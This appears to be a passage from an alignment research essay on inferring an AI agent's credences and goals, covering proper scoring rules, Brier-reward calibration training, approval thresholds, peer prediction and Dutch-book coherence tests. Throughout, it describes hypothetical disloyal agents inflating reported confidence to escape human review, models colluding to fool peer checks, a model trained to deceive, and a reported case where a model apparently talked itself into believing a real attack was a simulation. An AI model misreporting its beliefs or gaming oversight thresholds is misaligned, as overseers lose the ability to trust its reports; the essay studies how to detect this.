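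Karni tries to rely on real choices by letting people influence what happens. Suppose an insurance policy pays a man exactly enough to make up for any illness. He no longer cares whether he falls ill, so a worrying blood test gives him no new reason to diet. The theorist can infer from this pattern that the policy has the same utility in every state, and can use the policy as the fixed prize that Savage only assumed. Baccelli replies that this isn't always enough, because actions can have their own disutility, which can offset their effects on the probabilities so that the choices again look like those of an ordinary bettor.

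### Agents that may not be rational

So far the agents have all maximised expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, which is compatible with any reward function because some planner would always produce that behaviour from it.

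An agent that prescribes B to patients who can't tolerate A might be a competent planner that wants them to be well. It might also want them to be ill, but plan so badly that it always chooses the action that serves that goal worst. Or it might want nothing and prescribe B out of habit. If we don't assume that the agent is rational, we can't even infer how it ranks outcomes within a state.

The incompetent villain is about as simple an explanation as the competent helper, if we measure complexity as Armstrong and Mindermann do, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Putting one minus sign in front of the reward and another in front of the planner turns the helper into the villain. Explanations on which the agent wants nothing, or wants only to do whatever it does, are among the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people judging one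 another's motives must rely on shared assumptions about what is rational and what people are likely to want, which they can't have learned from observation alone.

They seem to be right, but the result is less alarming for AI systems than it sounds, because developers know something about how the planner was produced. Training that rewards success on many thousands of tasks is very unlikely to produce a system that reliably picks the worst option. It might well produce one that underrates rare harms, though, and even that small flaw could make a loyal agent look callous.

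### Choices in new situations

Even an observer who knows what an agent wants and that it maximises expected utility may not be able to infer everything it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work in a population where 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure level. The AI's next patients all take another drug that holds their blood pressure at that level.

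Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that give the same value for every probability in the original population. In one model, treatment 1 helps 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 helps 20%. In the other, treatment 1 helps 40% and treatment 0 helps 80%. The AI's earlier choices fit both models, so they don't show which treatment it will prefer for the new patients.

An observer can sometimes rule out a choice. To do this, the observer assumes that one treatment helps none of the patients whose blood pressure the drug changes, and that the other helps all of them. If the first treatment still helps more patients overall, an AI that wants to help will not choose the other. In the example the drug changes 60% of patients, which is too many for this test to rule out either treatment. Suppose it changed only 10%, and that treatment 1 helped all the remaining patients while treatment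 0 helped half of them. Treatment 1 would then help at least 90% of patients overall and treatment 0 at most 55%, so the AI would not choose treatment 0.

This reasoning depends on knowing what the AI is trying to achieve. If its goal is closely correlated with the outcome that observers measure but not identical to it, they can rule out fewer choices. Bellot and colleagues find that if observers know nothing about how the two are related, they can't infer anything about the AI's choices in the new situation.

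Some beliefs that matter greatly for alignment are especially hard to infer. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour can't show whether an AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person from another group would have fared equally well. Behaviour gives only a rough range for how much harm the AI believes it does. Suppose a new treatment helps 60% of patients and the old one helped 50%. The share of patients who would have recovered only on the old treatment could be anything from none to 40%, and an AI that knew both success rates could believe any figure in that range.

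### The credence that alignment would require

An observer who can't infer beliefs and aims together can still assume one and work out the other. Suppose the agent is aligned, so that its utilities are its patient's. If it prescribes A when B is worth 0.7, its credence that the patient will tolerate A must be at least 0.7. More generally, if an agent with principal H chooses *a*\*, alignment requires credences P such that

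$$\sum_s P(s)\,U_H(a^*,s)\;\ge\;\sum_s P(s)\,U_H(a,s)\quad\text{for every available action } a$$

This shows what the agent would have to believe for its choice to be aligned, not what it actually believes. We can compare that requirement with separate evidence of the agent's credence. The loyal agent's credence of 0.9 meets the requirement, but the callous agent's 0.5 does not.

If attacking a real system was a hundred times as bad as finishing the exercise was good, Claude Mythos 5, for example, would have had to be about 99% sure that it was in a simulation. The evidence probably did not justify such confidence, since copies of the model were more likely to interpret the same outputs as signs of a real system, though the original may have convinced itself.

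More choices narrow the range of possible credences. If an agent prescribes A when B is worth 0.85 and switches to B when B is worth 0.95, it is aligned only if its credence is between 0.85 and 0.95.

Sometimes no credence would make an agent's choice an aligned one. Suppose a disloyal agent has a credence of 0.5 and receives a fee for each prescription of A, worth 0.4 to the agent. It values A at 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so at the usual stakes it switches to B exactly where the loyal agent does. Now suppose that A is a weaker drug, worth only 0.5 to patients who tolerate it, and that B is worth 0.6. The agent values A at 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65 and still prescribes it, although B is better for every patient. An aligned agent would need a credence of at least 1.2 to make that choice, which is impossible, so either this agent isn't aligned or it isn't rational.

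Before drawing that conclusion, an observer should check that the agent's credence stayed the same between choices and that the figures for the patient's welfare are right. If B requires daily injections that the patient dreads, an agent that takes this into account may look disloyal to an observer who doesn't.

The callous agent's choices never expose it in this way, because they all fit a credence of 0.9. We need separate evidence that its credence is 0.5. That evidence might come from a probe of its internal activity or from its own reports. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests such reports against choices without assuming any particular utilities. A measurement accurate to within 0.1 is enough to show that a credence of 0.5 is below 0.7, but it may not be enough for a credence of 0.65.

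The credence that the evidence supports is a poor substitute for the agent's own credence, because using it would condemn an agent that is honestly mistaken. But it is a better substitute when the agent is more skilled. If a system forecasts accurately in similar cases where it has nothing to gain, it is unlikely to have arrived honestly at a credence of 0.9 from evidence that supports 0.5.

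## A forecaster paid for accuracy

If we ask the callous agent for its credence, it has a reason to say 0.9 instead of 0.5, because it wants to keep prescribing treatment A. Statisticians can partly solve this by paying the agent for its forecasts under a rule where it does best by reporting what it believes.

### Why honesty scores best

Such a payment is a *proper scoring rule*, and it is strictly proper if no other report does as well as the honest one. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Suppose an agent reports a probability *r* that a patient will tolerate a treatment. Let *x* be 1 if the patient does tolerate it and 0 if not. The agent's penalty is (*r* − *x*)². If its credence is *p*, the penalty it expects is

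$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The agent's report doesn't affect the term *p*(1 − *p*). Misreporting adds (*r* − *p*)², which is zero only if *r* = *p*. An agent with a credence of 0.5 expects a penalty of 0.25 if it reports 0.5 and 0.41 if it reports 0.9, so lying raises its expected penalty by 0.16.

Some penalties that look just as sensible don't have this property. If the penalty were the distance between *r* and *x*, an agent with a credence of 0.6 would expect to lose 0.6 − 0.2*r*, so it would do best to claim certainty by reporting *r* = 1.

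The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It equals the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the actual outcome, so an agent that claims certainty and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that current language models are trained to predict text by minimizing the negative of this score.

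Leonard Savage and others worked out what all proper scores have in common. Take any convex curve G, meaning one that never bends downwards. For each report *r*, draw the line that touches the curve at *r*. Pay the agent the height of that line at 1 if the event happens, and its height at 0 if it doesn't. An agent with credence *p* then expects the height of the line at *p*:

$$G(r)+G'(r)(p-r)$$

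A convex curve never falls below any of these lines, so the agent's expected payment is at most G(*p*), which it gets by reporting *p*. If the curve has no straight stretches, any other report has a lower expected payment. The curve G(*p*) = *p*² gives the Brier score, apart from a term that the report can't affect.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that these rules differ in how much they reward gathering information. An expert who may flip a coin as often as they like before forecasting will report honestly under any of them, but will flip it more often under some than others.

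The derivation assumes that the agent wants the payment and that the payment is worth the same to it whatever happens. A scored forecast is a kind of bet, so it has the same problem as other bets. If money would be worth only half as much to Mr Smith after his wife's death, he would report the same misleading two-thirds under the Brier score that his bets implied.

### Training with a Brier reward

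Developers often train language models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. A model then loses nothing by guessing, or by presenting a guess as a certainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term. Their model states an answer and its confidence *q* that the answer is correct, and the reward is

$$R = x-(q-x)^2$$

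where *x* is now 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

Damani and colleagues prove that a model can't exploit the Brier term by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, which gives *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating the true probability that it is. The Brier term alone would not achieve this, because an answer that is sure to be wrong can score as well as one that is sure to be right.

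Adding a logarithmic score would not work either. An answer with an even chance of being correct would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is worse than the 0 for an answer that is sure to be wrong. Damani and colleagues show that a suitable reward exists for any bounded proper score, such as the Brier score.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and then its confidence. In a separate run, they trained on 15,000 math problems.

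The paper measures calibration error by sorting the answers into ten groups by stated confidence, finding the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaging the gaps.

| Training data | Test data | Calibration error, correctness reward only | Calibration error, Brier term added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
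| Mathematics | mathematics | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | five other datasets | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Accuracy on the original tasks fell only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1% on HotpotQA and from 72.9% to 72.7% on mathematics. On unfamiliar tasks the Brier term still reduced the error a great deal, but the remaining gap of 0.21 was large, equivalent to a forecaster being 80% confident and right 59% of the time.

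Most of the gain came from the reward, not from having the model analyze its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues had the model rewarded only for correctness write the same analysis, its error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. The Brier-trained model's error was 0.09 even without the analysis.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *ConfTuner* with a different method, applying a Brier loss directly to the probabilities that a model assigns to each confidence figure from 0 to 100. Across five datasets, the average calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model and from 0.44 to 0.19 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model.

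### What the training selects

The derivation showing that honest reports earn the best expected Brier score assumes an agent that already has a credence, wants the payment, and chooses its report to get it. Training involves no payment. An algorithm adjusts the network to make outputs like those that scored well more likely, and this would work just as well if the network wanted nothing. The derivation therefore doesn't establish that these models report their beliefs.

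In the theorem of Damani and colleagues, *p* is the true probability that the answer is correct, not the model's credence. They note that once the model has answered, this probability is strictly either 0 or 1, although a predictor with limited information can still be uncertain. In practice, the training rewards the model for giving a figure that matches how often answers of that sort are correct.

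A system can produce accurate confidence figures without access to the beliefs of the model that gave the answers. Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to judge the answers of the model trained only for correctness, and on HotpotQA this judge had a calibration error of only 0.07. Its figures came from the judge, so they were not the first model's sincere reports. The Brier-trained model may likewise have learned to predict whether its answers will be marked correct, using a skill separate from whatever guides its other decisions.

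There is some evidence, though, that the Brier-trained model's reports do draw on something like its own view of the question. On unfamiliar tasks, it was better calibrated than the separate judge, but only slightly, with a calibration error of 0.21 against 0.24. Damani and colleagues suggest that this may be because it could use the same internal representations for its answers and its confidence, but they also offer two other possible explanations.

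Low calibration error doesn't show that a model's confidence is very informative about individual questions. A model that is right 62% of the time could report 62% confidence every time and have no calibration error. Damani and colleagues therefore also checked how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Their model gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is informative, but an observer would need more to know what the model believed about a particular patient.

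Suppose a loyal and a disloyal medical agent both go through this training. Both learn to give accurate figures on scored questions, which shows us that both can. They would differ only where a false report could get the disloyal agent something it wants, and the training contained no such cases.

### When the report decides what happens

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor choosing between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall. The mayor asks the local weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner, how likely it is to rain. Under an ordinary proper scoring rule, exaggerating the risk of rain lowers the forecaster's expected score a little, but it may win the hall a booking.

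Boutilier proposes deducting from the forecaster's pay whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. The forecaster then has no stake in the decision and again does best by reporting honestly. He proves that a payment makes honesty the best strategy only if it equals a proper score minus that gain.

The mayor therefore has to know how much the forecaster stands to gain, and a small error in that estimate can leave room for a much larger error in the report. If the deduction is too small by 0.01 in Brier units, the forecaster can shift the report by up to 0.1 without losing overall, because a shift of 0.1 worsens the expected score by only 0.1² = 0.01. Fortunately, the forecaster profits only by moving the report past the point where the mayor's decision changes, and near that point the mayor is almost indifferent between the options.

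Developers can't easily charge an AI agent money. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies a principal who can't make such a deduction. The agent reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed. A proper score rewards the agent for an accurate report, and the same report determines whether the agent may act without human review. The principal controls only the approval rule.

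Suppose the principal wants to let an agent prescribe treatment A only if its credence is at least 0.7, and that approval is worth 0.04 to the agent in Brier units. If the principal approves every report of 0.7 or more, an agent with a credence of 0.6 can report 0.7, which loses it 0.01 in expected score and gains it 0.04 from approval. Any agent with a credence between 0.5 and 0.7 will do the same, because the expected loss from reporting 0.7 only reaches the value of approval at a credence of 0.5, where it is (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04.

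If the bar is 0.9 instead, an agent with a credence of 0.6 would lower its expected payment by 0.09 if it reported 0.9, which is more than approval is worth to it. It reports honestly, and the principal turns it down. An agent with a credence of 0.8 loses only 0.01 by reporting 0.9, so it does that and is approved. At a credence of 0.7, the loss is 0.04, which equals the value of approval, so the agent is indifferent. With the higher bar, the principal therefore approves the agents it wanted to approve.

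| Credence | Report if the bar is 0.7 | Approved? | Report if the bar is 0.9 | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | no | 0.45 | no |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | yes | 0.60 | no |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | yes | 0.90 | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | yes | 0.95 | yes |

Under the Brier score, the principal should set the bar at its threshold plus the square root of approval's value, here 0.7 + √0.04 = 0.9. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that an equivalent bar works for every strictly proper score, as long as approval isn't worth too much. The bar is the report at which an agent whose belief is exactly at the threshold would lose as much expected score by exaggerating as it would gain from approval. With a logarithmic score and approval worth 0.04 in its units, the bar would be about 0.82.

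To set the bar, the principal must know the scoring rule, the lowest credence worth approving, and how much the agent values approval compared with accuracy. It does not need to know how common each credence is. The difficult part is knowing how much the agent values approval. If approval is worth 0.09 to the agents, those with credences as low as 0.6 will pass a bar at 0.9. If it is worth 0.01, good agents with credences between 0.7 and 0.8 will fail the same bar.

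Lovén and Tarkoma suggest using the training reward to determine how much the agent values approval, measured as the weight on being allowed to act relative to the weight on being accurate. But if Christiano is right that a system may not be pursuing its training objective, a developer could know both weights exactly and still be wrong about how much the agent values approval.

If approval is worth more than 0.09 in this example, no bar works, because an agent at the threshold loses only (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 even by claiming certainty. If it is worth 0.16, every agent with a credence above 0.6 will claim certainty. The principal can then lower approval's expected value to 0.09 by granting it to a random 56% of the agents that claim certainty. This keeps out the agents below 0.7 but turns away 44% of those the principal wanted to approve.

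Even a perfectly placed approval threshold hides what the agent believes. Every agent with a credence between 0.7 and 0.9 reports 0.9, so nobody can infer the credence from the report. This is harmless if the report is used only to decide on approval, but not if a doctor treats 0.9 as the agent's actual credence, or if an investigator later wants to know whether the agent acted in good faith.

The principal could preserve this information by approving each agent with a probability equal to its report. Each agent would then report 0.02 more than its credence, except close to certainty, and the principal could subtract 0.02 to recover the credence. But the principal would approve an agent with a credence of 0.5 about half the time. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no straight-line rule of this kind can perfectly separate good agents from bad ones. In this setup, the principal has to choose between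 learning the credence and making the best approval decisions.

In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) tested the theory on open-weight language models by drawing several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. The results supported all five hypotheses across 540 configurations. Selecting responses this way favours inflated reports whether or not the model has approval as a goal, so inflated confidence alone isn't a sign of bad intent. It is also slow to detect, because the number of observed outcomes needed grows with the inverse square of the inflation. Detecting an inflation of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 outcomes, and detecting one of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000.

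### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also affect its own score by changing the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run on a bank. The higher the figure, the more readers withdraw their money. In their example, the probability of a run after publication equals the published figure only when that figure is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. They call these three forecasts fixed points and treat them as the honest ones.

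Under the Brier score, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected penalty of 0.09. By the formula in the example, forecasting a certain run would cause one with a probability of about 0.95, so the expected penalty would be only about 0.05. A system that optimized only its score would therefore forecast a certain run and very probably cause it, even though it could have published an honest forecast of 0.1, in which case the bank would most likely have survived.

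Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve this in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has cases in which the only honest forecast doesn't have the highest expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions, a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never both honest and best. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best forecast and the probabilities that resulted from it was 0.10.

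With only two outcomes, a specially designed proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. But it makes accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast badly where accuracy adds little to its score. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a model with two outcomes and the possibility of audits.

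A more promising approach is to change how the system learns. Developers can hold the probability of a run fixed while they adjust the forecast towards it, then let the new forecast take effect, and repeat. The system is then not rewarded for moving the outcome, and under suitable conditions its forecasts settle at a fixed point that depends on where they start. In the bank example, they would settle at 0.1 if they started below 0.6, and at 0.9 if they started above it. A forecast of 0.9 would be honest but would probably ruin the bank, so even a forecaster that reports its true credence may serve its principal badly.

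### Questions whose answers nobody observes

All these payments depend on somebody eventually observing the outcome. If an agent prescribes treatment B, nobody finds out whether the patient would have tolerated A. Many of the questions we would most like to ask an AI system also have outcomes that nobody will observe. An impossibility theorem for honest reporting, which concerns the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, limits what any training can guarantee. Some methods partly address the problem by using other agents' answers in place of the missing outcome.

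Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) is a scoring method for surveys. Respondents answer a question and estimate how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than respondents predicted.

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever skipped their medication, and people tend to think their own experience is common. Those who have skipped it expect 40% of respondents to say yes, and those who haven't expect 20%. Someone who has skipped it therefore expects an average estimate of 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 20% = 28%. They expect "yes" to be more common than predicted, so they do best to say yes. Someone who hasn't skipped it expects 20% to say yes and an average estimate of 24%. They expect "no" to be more common than predicted, so they too do best to tell the truth.

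The method can be used without knowing who really skipped their medication. It assumes that there are many respondents and that they would all have the same expectations if it weren't for their own experience.

*Peer prediction* is a family of related methods, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapt one of them to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They put the same question to several models. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, both with and without seeing another model's answer. The model whose answer the expert saw then receives

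$$\log \Pr(\text{target's answer}\mid\text{source's answer})-\log \Pr(\text{target's answer})$$

where the source is the model being scored and the target is the one whose answer the expert predicts. The idea is that an informed, honest answer helps to predict what others will say. Somebody who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models have the same prior beliefs, honest answers form an equilibrium, so no model gains by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives the models a higher reward. If the prior beliefs differ, approximately the same guarantee holds for a large and varied enough pool of models.

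They also tried the method on a model that had learned to deceive. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Then, without an answer key, they trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert was about 60 times smaller than the model. Training on a judge model's verdicts instead of peer-prediction scores gave worse results, even with a judge about 50 times larger than the expert.

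It is encouraging that such a weak model can help correct a stronger one, since developers may soon have to oversee systems more capable than any they trust. But only one of the four models that supplied answers in this experiment was told to deceive. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems do not cover collusion, which is a serious gap. If all the models swapped "yes" and "no", their answers would predict one another just as well as before, and an expert that had learned about the swap would score them as highly as honest answers.

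Copies of the same model wouldn't need to agree on a code to give matching reports, because they would tend to share the same errors and aims. If a hospital checked a disloyal agent's reports against those of three copies, all four would probably recommend treatment A.

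## Stock forecasts and bets that cannot lose

Peer prediction compares one agent's answers with another's. An observer can also compare a single agent's answers with each other. Neither method requires knowing the outcome. If an agent gives a patient a 0.9 probability of tolerating treatment A and a 0.2 probability of not tolerating it, at least one of the figures is wrong, whatever happens to the patient.

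An agent's credences are *coherent* if they obey the laws of probability. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti published a theorem showing that credences are coherent exactly when no gambler can be sure of winning money by betting against the agent.

### Credences as prices

Suppose the agent treats each credence as a price. If its credence in a claim is 0.9, it will buy or sell, for 0.9, a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. A gambler can then sell the agent one ticket on each of its two claims for a total of 1.1. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the gambler gains 0.1 whichever claim is true. A set of bets that wins in every possible outcome is a *Dutch book*.

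Coherent credences are safe from bets that cannot lose. If the credences come from a probability distribution, each ticket's price equals its average payout under that distribution. Any set of trades therefore has an average profit of zero, so it can't make a profit in every outcome.

Conversely, the gambler can profit from any incoherent credences, whatever happens. For each possible outcome, write a list with a 1 for every claim that would be true and a 0 for every claim that would be false. Coherent credences are weighted averages of these lists, with the probabilities of the outcomes as weights. Incoherent credences lie outside the region that these averages fill. The gambler finds the nearest point in the region, then buys tickets on claims whose credence would have to rise to reach it and sells tickets on claims whose credence would have to fall. The number of tickets traded on each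 claim is proportional to the change in its credence. Because the region is convex, these trades together make a profit in every outcome.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) looked for bets that could not lose against language models' forecasts of stock returns. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock would fall the next day by no more than one standard deviation of its recent returns, and 0.3833 that it would rise by less than one standard deviation. It gave a probability of 0.8167 that the return would be in one of these two ranges. The ranges don't overlap, so the last figure should have been 0.7833, the sum of the other two.

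A gambler with a total stake of 1 can buy a third of a ticket on each of the two ranges, for 0.2611 in total, and sell a third of a ticket on the combined range for 0.2722. If the return falls in either range, the gambler collects a third and pays out a third; otherwise, no ticket pays. The gambler keeps the difference of about 0.011 in every case.

With more events, the best bets are harder to spot. Write *p*ᵢ for the credence in event *i* and *b*ᵢ for the gambler's stake on it, which is negative for a sale. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The largest sure profit is

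$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

The limit on total stakes stops the gambler from increasing the profit just by betting more. The problem is linear, so linear programming can find the exact maximum. The largest sure profit also equals the smallest change that would make the agent coherent. If that profit is 0.011, the agent could fix its credences without moving any of them by more than 0.011.

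### A hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar sampled 100 stock-date pairs between August and December 2025. They gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. They split the next day's return into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and asked about each event in a separate session. Across all variations, they collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

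GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, was the most coherent, with an average sure profit of 0.002 per unit staked. The profit reached 0.01 on six of the 100 stock-days. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, averaging 0.199, so on a typical stock-day at least one of its probabilities was off by about 0.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005.

Accuracy varied much less, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof that moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones improves their total Brier score in every possible outcome. But the guaranteed improvement grows with the square of the distance moved. In the stock example it is only about 0.0001 per question, so a model can be noticeably incoherent without losing much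 accuracy.

Andrews and Sarkar added notes from the person asking to the request, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and most of these notes made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Some raised the sure profit about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from one that gave an uninformed gut feeling of 70%. Such notes may pull many answers upwards, so that the model gives too high a probability to both an event and its opposite.

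Random variation explains little of the incoherence, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repetitions. Asking about all 14 events in one query nearly eliminated the incoherence. The model could therefore give coherent answers when it saw the questions together, but it often didn't in separate sessions.

The method also works on forecasts that nobody can score yet. Andrews and Sarkar asked about one-day returns two, five and ten years ahead and found sure profits averaging between 0.007 and 0.008.

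### What earlier checks found

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed checks of this kind for systems whose answers humans can't grade. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. Rotating or mirroring the board in ways that don't affect the game sometimes changed the program's estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69%.

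They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The probabilities a model gives for an event and its negation should add up to 1, but GPT-3.5's total was off by more than 0.2 in 53% of cases, and GPT-4's in 11%. GPT-4 improved less on a harder check, which tested whether conditional probabilities were consistent with Bayes' rule. It had strong violations in 59% of cases, compared with 69% for GPT-3.5.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) extended the approach to ten checks. One requires the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, to equal the probability of both. Among the forecasters tested, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from prediction markets, and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the simple negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on the market questions and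 −0.36 on the news questions.

Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts so that a gambler could not profit from inconsistencies on a chosen check. The adjusted forecasts were more coherent on that check, but they were not reliably more coherent on other checks or more accurate. Coherence and accuracy are probably correlated in part because better models do better at both.

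### Coherence over time

An agent also needs to change its credences coherently when it learns something. It can expect a credence to change, but the average of its possible new credences, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, must equal its current credence. Suppose its credence that a patient will tolerate treatment A is 0.9. It is about to see a blood test that is positive for 60% of patients who can't tolerate A and 20% of those who can. It should expect a positive result with probability 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24. By Bayes' theorem, its credence should fall to 0.75 if the result is positive and rise to about 0.947 if it is negative. The weighted average of these is 0.9, the credence it started with.

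Now suppose that the agent ignores bad news. Its credence stays at 0.9 after a positive result but still rises to 0.947 after a negative one, so its average credence after the test is 0.936. A gambler who knows this can pay the agent 0.9 today for a ticket on the patient tolerating A and sell it back tomorrow, gaining 0.047 if the test is negative and nothing if it is positive. Today the gambler also sells the agent a ticket that pays 0.047 if the test is negative, for which the agent will pay 0.76 × 0.047 = 0.036. The gambler ends up 0.036 ahead after either result.

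*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) proves that the largest share of its wealth an agent can be made to lose for certain is D/(1 + D), where D is the distance between its current prediction and the average prediction it expects to make later. Here D is 0.036, so the share is about 3.5%.

This kind of incoherence is especially relevant to alignment because it may appear in an agent that interprets evidence to suit its goal, as Claude Mythos 5 seems to have done in its cybersecurity test. Developers can look for it by asking a model how likely each possible result is, then giving each result to a separate copy of the model. Reason and colleagues call incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict". In other kinds of predictive model, they found that it changed which data the models chose to collect, but how much harm those changes did depended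 mainly on accuracy.

Language models have a mixed record of following the rules of probability. *From Drift to Coherence* describes how a model's probabilities drift at first when it answers the same question repeatedly, although it has learned nothing new. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested how models update their probabilities in an invented world of proteins, where the researchers could calculate the right answers and the models couldn't have memorised them. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. They did far better when they could reason and run code, and could then closely approximate answers that have no exact formula.

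An agent can do worse by following Bayes' rule if its starting assumptions are wrong. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measured how far various ways of updating departed from the rule. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb and often gave better results on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world were wrong.

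### Honest incoherence

If an agent's reports are incoherent, they can't all be the credences of an ideally rational agent, but they aren't necessarily lies. Yamin and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent. We also can't reasonably demand perfect coherence, because checking a set of claims for it is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of claims grows.

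Training can also produce incoherence without any intent to deceive. Dragonevskiy imagines a model that learns to predict text by two equally common authors, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it. Suppose the style of a question indicates the right author 80% of the time. A model that predicts perfectly will then give the claim a probability of 0.8 in the first author's style and 0.2 in the second's. Each answer correctly predicts the text, but a gambler can buy a ticket at 0.2, sell one at 0.8 and keep 0.6. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the text as well as possible.

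It may even be unclear which number to treat as the reported credence. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it didn't. When they took the probability that the model's next word would be "yes" as its credence, it rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When they had it write out its probabilities instead, it put both on the same side of 0.5 in only 57 pairs.

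### Coherent nonsense

Coherent reports can be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Dragonevskiy makes the same point with a flat-earther whose beliefs all agree with each other. Both will lose money when the results come in, but nobody can build a Dutch book against them.

Training a model to be coherent can make this worse. Dragonevskiy fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a penalty equal to the profit a gambler could make from its answers. The typical profit from bets on a claim and its negation fell from 0.24 to 0.003, but in two of the four runs, the model's accuracy on questions that required a chain of reasoning fell to chance. The model could avoid the penalty by giving everything a probability of 0.5, or by giving extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to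 do with the truth. Adding a Brier penalty on facts with known answers largely solved the problem, and eight of ten new runs met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance.

De Finetti's theorem works in both directions, so if no Dutch book can be made against the agent's answers, some probability distribution fits all of them. Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that no further test of those answers could then show them to be irrational. The distribution may still differ from what the agent believes.

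### The price of a consistent lie

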